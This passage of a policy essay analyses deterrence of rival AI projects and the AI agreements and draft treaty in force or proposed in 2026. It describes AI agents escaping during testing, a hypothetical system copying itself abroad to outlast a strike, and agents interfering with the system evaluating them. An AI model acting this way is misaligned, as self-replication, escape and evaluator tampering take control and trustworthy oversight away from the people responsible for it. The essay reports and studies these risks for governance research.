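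In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a race between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in a single round each side does better by sabotaging the other. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. Repeated rounds helped sustain cooperation in the simpler game of compliance and retaliation, so their effect depends on what else the players can do.

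In Root's basic game, the states carry out sabotage, whereas MAIM is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. The model is therefore better support for the forecast that states would attack each other's projects than for the hope that threats alone would keep the peace.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. In this forecast MAIM restrains the United States only if all three happen, which has a probability of about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower and rising to 39 per cent if each is ten points higher. The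 estimates are one researcher's judgements, not measured frequencies.

### AI systems that outlast the strike

All of these analyses assume that the threatened government can stop its project. If a copy of the AI system has already moved to rented servers in three other countries, the government could comply with the threat and the copy would be unaffected. Bombing the original data centre would not reach the copy either, and bombing the rented servers would mean attacking countries that had no part in the project. The attackers might not even find the copy, since a handful of chips can run a large model.

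A system that wanted to keep running and knew about the threat might have a reason to copy itself before the strike. Nobody has shown that a system would reason this way, but if one did, a public threat could encourage the escape it was meant to prevent.

Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish when a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it. A commenter on their essay defends MAIM by arguing that it concerns the vulnerability of AI projects, not attacks by AI systems. That is a fair reading, but it means MAIM is of little use once a system has escaped.

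In a RAND exercise, participants played the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was behind the attack was a key need, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. Until the advisers knew, a strike on a foreign data centre might have hit a country that was itself a victim of the attack.

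Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the MAIM stalemate would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, because states would disable a project before it produced a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with very little supervision, would raise that danger. MAIM's main advantage over a penalty imposed after a breach is that early sabotage would prevent a system from existing, and so from copying itself, whatever its goals might have been.

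A threat to disable AI projects works only if its trigger comes before the first system that can escape and do serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a company's routine testing, long before there was anything that Hendrycks and colleagues would call a superintelligence. A threat against fully automated AI research would not have prevented that attack. MIRI's earlier trigger might have prevented such agents from existing, but states would have had to threaten the large data centres on which ordinary commercial AI already depended.

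Keeping projects open to sabotage could also make escapes more likely. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch a project and interfere with it without firing missiles. Some of the same weaknesses could help a thief steal the model or an AI agent escape.

Other RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled attacks. Better defences could limit the harm from an escaped system even if nobody knew who had built it or where it was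 running. But their strategy is not meant to slow AI development, so it would not reduce the number of systems that might escape.

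## What AI agreements and draft treaties say about breach

Governments could settle in advance how they will respond to a breach, so that nobody has to decide in a crisis whether to attack a data centre. The AI agreements in place in early December 2026 barely do this. Most name no penalty, and the only large fines apply to companies.

### Agreements already in place

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. States that ratify its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that public authorities' AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks from private ones. They report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. The convention sets no sanction for a state that breaches it. It does not cover national defence,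 and a party can withdraw on a few months' notice.

The European Union's AI Act, a law for one market rather than a pact between rivals, lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for a negligent breach as well as an intentional one. It can also order a model off the European market, which is a form of denial. However, these rules apply to models that companies put on that market, so a research prototype that never leaves the laboratory may fall outside them.

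The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, not frontier models, so an incident without physical damage might not count. The Commission, which alone enforces this part of the Act, reads the definition more broadly and includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. It's less clear whether this reading covers a model that breaks into someone else's computers.

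The accord that six American companies signed with the White House in September 2026 relies on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and a company that ignores it risks bad publicity or a stricter law, but not a fine. The "Paris call for AI safety and security" appeared in November. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Nobody has explained how these promises will be enforced, and the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed.

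The promise to shut systems down could still be useful, because it affects the system directly. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

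After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. By November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. A government that failed to send a warning would face no set penalty. After an agent escapes, though, the channel might help more than a penalty would, because the victim's government could learn of the intrusion within hours if the other side knew about it and chose to call.

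Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the only evidence of what they agreed about military AI is what officials said afterwards. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who gave two versions of the agreement in one sentence: humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese state news agency's account, as Rediff quotes it, is about keeping AI under human control in general.

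The difference between "any decision" and "major actions" could determine whether a breach has occurred. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine fly the last 500 metres to their target under AI control, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Such a drone might violate the first version but probably not the second. UN talks that might have produced a clearer rule ended in November without one. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding limits on autonomous weapons, but the talks required consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Negotiators gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which need not be binding.

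| Agreement | Whom it binds | How a breach would come to light | Penalty | Control on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | States' own reports | None for states | None |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Companies that supply the EU market | Companies' reports; Commission inquiries | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; removal from the market | None |
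| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and outside auditors | None | None |
| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies, voluntarily | Companies' warnings; some independent tests | None announced | None |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments, politically | Each side's own warnings | None | None |
| Trump-Xi understanding | Two leaders, politically | No agreed method | None | None |

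None of these agreements limits anyone's chips. The existing chip controls are national export rules. The San Francisco Declaration on chip supply does not specify a penalty either.

### The clauses of MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two versions of a far more demanding proposed agreement, which would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. One is in the paper by Scher and colleagues. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's researchers. Both versions present their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

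The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, already exceeds that limit, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Scher and colleagues. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to *post-training*, the further training of a finished model. Any set of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored site.

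Most of the web version's clauses are about verification. Members would have 120 days to gather their larger chip clusters in declared sites and register them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. A new agency would track each new chip from the factory, monitor how operators use the chips, and interview researchers. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If the agency received credible information about a suspicious site, its council could order a *challenge inspection*, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

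Other clauses deny a state the means to breach. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off. The agency can slow the connections between chips to hinder large training runs, and pause an approved run that shows worrying behaviour. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. This also penalises states for staying out, much like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

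A member accused of a breach has five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures fail or time is short, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centres. Such an attack would physically stop the project, so it is denial by force, but the threat of one is also meant to deter breaches. The other members keep observing the limits throughout, which spares them the shared harm of abandoning the treaty, although sanctions or a war would still hurt them.

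The ban on research covers more efficient training methods, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. It depends on each government punishing researchers who break it. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. But if an AI agent discovers a better training method while working on a permitted task, there may be nobody to deter. The web version partly addresses this by requiring governments to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries.

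The versions differ on who decides that a breach has occurred. The web draft has a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. It decides most matters, including challenge inspections, by majority, so no country can veto those decisions. The council in Scher and colleagues' version starts with only the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, so a finding against either country would need that country's agreement. The two governments would probably accept this more easily, but it restores the veto that majority voting was meant to remove.

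### A state that breaches in secret

Suppose a member leaves 320 H100s off the register and uses them for a banned run. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would take 90 days. If another member became suspicious in the first month, inspectors could reach the site within a couple of weeks, after the five days for an explanation, a council vote and the 24 hours for access.

With 10,000 hidden chips, the same run would take about three days, and no procedure is that fast. The inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began, which is why so much of the draft deals with registers and chip tracking. Challenge inspections could help, but the draft allows only 20 a year in each country unless the council raises the limit. If intelligence services had narrowed the search to 200 buildings, 20 inspections would have a one-in-ten chance of including the right one.

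The 24 hours before access also help an operator who is cheating. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it hard to remove the chips, but the operator could send a 200-gigabyte model over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in less than half an hour.

A state might be able to breach the draft treaty without hiding any chips, because the draft leaves clusters below the 16-chip limit unmonitored. A cluster at about that limit could perform 10²² FLOP, the point at which runs need approval, in 18 days, and 10²³ FLOP, the ceiling for post-training, in six months. A state could therefore take a powerful model from before the treaty and train it past the legal limit on equipment that inspectors never see. Reaching the main ban of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one such cluster five years, but 30 of them working together could do it in two months. The draft forbids states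 to link small clusters in this way and bans research that would make it easier, but it cannot withdraw methods that researchers have already published.

### A state that leaves openly

The web draft lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, wording it shares with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The member must spend its 12 months' notice giving up or destroying its larger chip clusters and chipmaking machines, but a state that wants a forbidden model has no reason to cooperate. It could expel the inspectors on the day it gives notice, and it would have less work to do because the draft would already have gathered the chips in a few large sites. But everyone would know where the sites were, which would make sanctions and strikes easier to target. Scher and colleagues accept a short breakout time so that people can keep using existing AI, and they rely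 on other states being willing to act in time.

Other governments' willingness to act would depend on which country was leaving. A small country that imports its chips could not replace what it lost, and few governments would fear confronting it. If the United States or China left, the others would have to threaten a nuclear power that already owned or could make most of what it needed.

The draft allows members to take Protective Actions against outsiders and former members, and cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That claim is as doubtful here as it is for strikes without a treaty, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, and a state that has not joined the agreement has not consented to being bombed under it. Members do promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but a government whose data centres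 had been hit would find that promise hard to keep.

A member could also attack by mistake, because it may act alone on evidence it considers credible and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

### A system that escapes although its state complied

None of the draft's 15 articles deals directly with an AI system that escapes. Suppose a company legally runs a model it trained before the treaty, and the model copies itself to rented chips abroad and breaks into several networks. The company and its government have complied with every limit on chips and training, and the draft does not forbid hacking, so the council would have no breach to punish. Protective Actions would not apply either, unless someone could show that the model was trying to build a superintelligence.

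The controls on chips would still limit the agent. If it ran thousands of copies of itself at once, most would need chips at monitored sites, where operators declare their work and inspectors can rerun some of it to check the declarations. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing an undeclared program there, whatever its goals and whoever started it. A few copies on small private clusters could keep running undetected.

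If the agent began to train a successor, the treaty would apply. One article requires a member that discovers a run above the limits to report it and stop it, but sets no automatic penalty for hosting it. This is a sensible rule for unintended breaches, because a government that reports quickly has little to fear from it. Under another article, however, any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and members may use force against a "State or other actor" that makes such an attempt. A government could therefore be attacked over a run it had not known about, and would have little time to convince others that it had not known.

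### Why the draft would stop development early

The weakness in the escape case is one reason the draft would have states stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on training would no longer be enough after that, because the system could do harm just by running. Governments would also have to control how people use AI, which would mean far more intrusive monitoring of far more computers.

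They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when in development a dangerous ability will appear, so a limit that seems safe may already be too high. Chips spread to more places every year, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may start building secret sites. They add that an AI system able to do AI research could find more efficient methods, which would undo the effect of a limit on hardware.

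Efficiency sometimes improves in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing work needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would let a run of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP achieve what now takes 10²⁴. The draft would therefore let developers use only approved methods in monitored runs, so that an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

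The argument for stopping early is persuasive if the dangerous system has not been built yet. It is too late for that approach to prevent intrusions like those in 2026, because the agents responsible already exist and the draft would let similar ones keep running. A treaty meant to prevent such intrusions as well would need rules on how developers test and contain agents.

### Other proposals

Political leaders called in September 2026 for a UN body on AI. Such a body could set standards and collect reports, but the United States and China could still veto binding sanctions in the Security Council. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, and Biometric Update notes that it was still unclear who could enforce any rules. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes sharp differences among governments over what makes AI dangerous,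 especially between richer and poorer countries.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a narrower pact. The U.S. and Chinese governments would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, a sudden growth in computing power, or increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests. Both would slow or pause specified work when the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. They would not need to share values or agree on a speed for AI development.

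Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. She chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. These lists suggest how a penalty might work without a world court, because foreign banks treat listed countries with more caution and those countries lose business. A similar list for AI could make chip suppliers and cloud companies wary of listed countries, although it would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips.

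Most of the warning signs appear inside a laboratory, which is a harder problem. A company that reported one might slow only its own country, so it would have a reason to ignore the sign unless the pause applied to both sides. Applying the test also takes judgement. Wagman says that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, which sounds like one of her signs, but each government could dispute whether it was serious enough. Her pact would still do more than a penalty triggered by a system's escape, because the pause is supposed to come before systems develop the dangerous ability.

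Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain AI development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

If mutual restraint is best for both countries, each one's confidence that the other will hold back matters more than punishment. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. A country that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at *r* gets 4*r* on average by holding back and 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*) by racing, so holding back is better when *r* is above two thirds. If *r* is one half, the country would do better to hold back if it faced an expected penalty of 1 for racing, which lowers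 the threshold to one third, or if an inspection raised *r* to three quarters. Shih and colleagues similarly expect verification to widen the range of issues on which China and the United States can cooperate. This example assumes that a country does worse by winning alone than by stopping together, which advocates of a race deny.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a strict treaty is that the governments concerned do not want one. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing, and suggest starting with modest steps such as exchanging information. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger.

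American voters may support AI safety rules more than their government does. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep such rules even if doing so slows development. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November 2026, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even a Congress that could override a veto could not negotiate a treaty, because only the president can.

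The United States might not have to wait for a treaty to slow down AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from them, so the American lead might shrink less than people fear. Scher and colleagues, whose estimate of the gap is similar, conclude that the United States cannot stop alone. Both can be true, because a leader can slow down for a while without being overtaken but cannot stop for decades.

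Sovereignty is another obstacle, because the draft would require governments to admit foreign inspectors to their most sensitive sites at a day's notice. Its defenders can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has allowed challenge inspections since 1997. That treaty is stricter in one respect, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, while the draft requires a majority in favour. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although some openly accused others of cheating. States apparently accept intrusive inspection powers that they are then reluctant to use.

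The power to monitor could also be abused. The draft suggests tracking where some AI researchers work and travel, which a repressive government could use as a pretext to follow critics. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in fewer than ten people, and propose shared control and narrow mandates. Their comparison supports monitoring only if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. US courts might also block part of the scheme. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers AI algorithms, though not a model's parameters. They consider a system for classifying AI research a classic case of prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which US courts rarely allow.

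Finally, a long halt would deprive the world of whatever better AI might have brought, including new medicines. Scher and colleagues do not deny this. They would keep existing models available and make exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but people would lose the benefits of more capable general systems, possibly for decades. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies this loss. A government that puts the chance at one in 10,000 would see the same treaty as an enormous sacrifice for very little benefit, and would be the member most tempted to leave.
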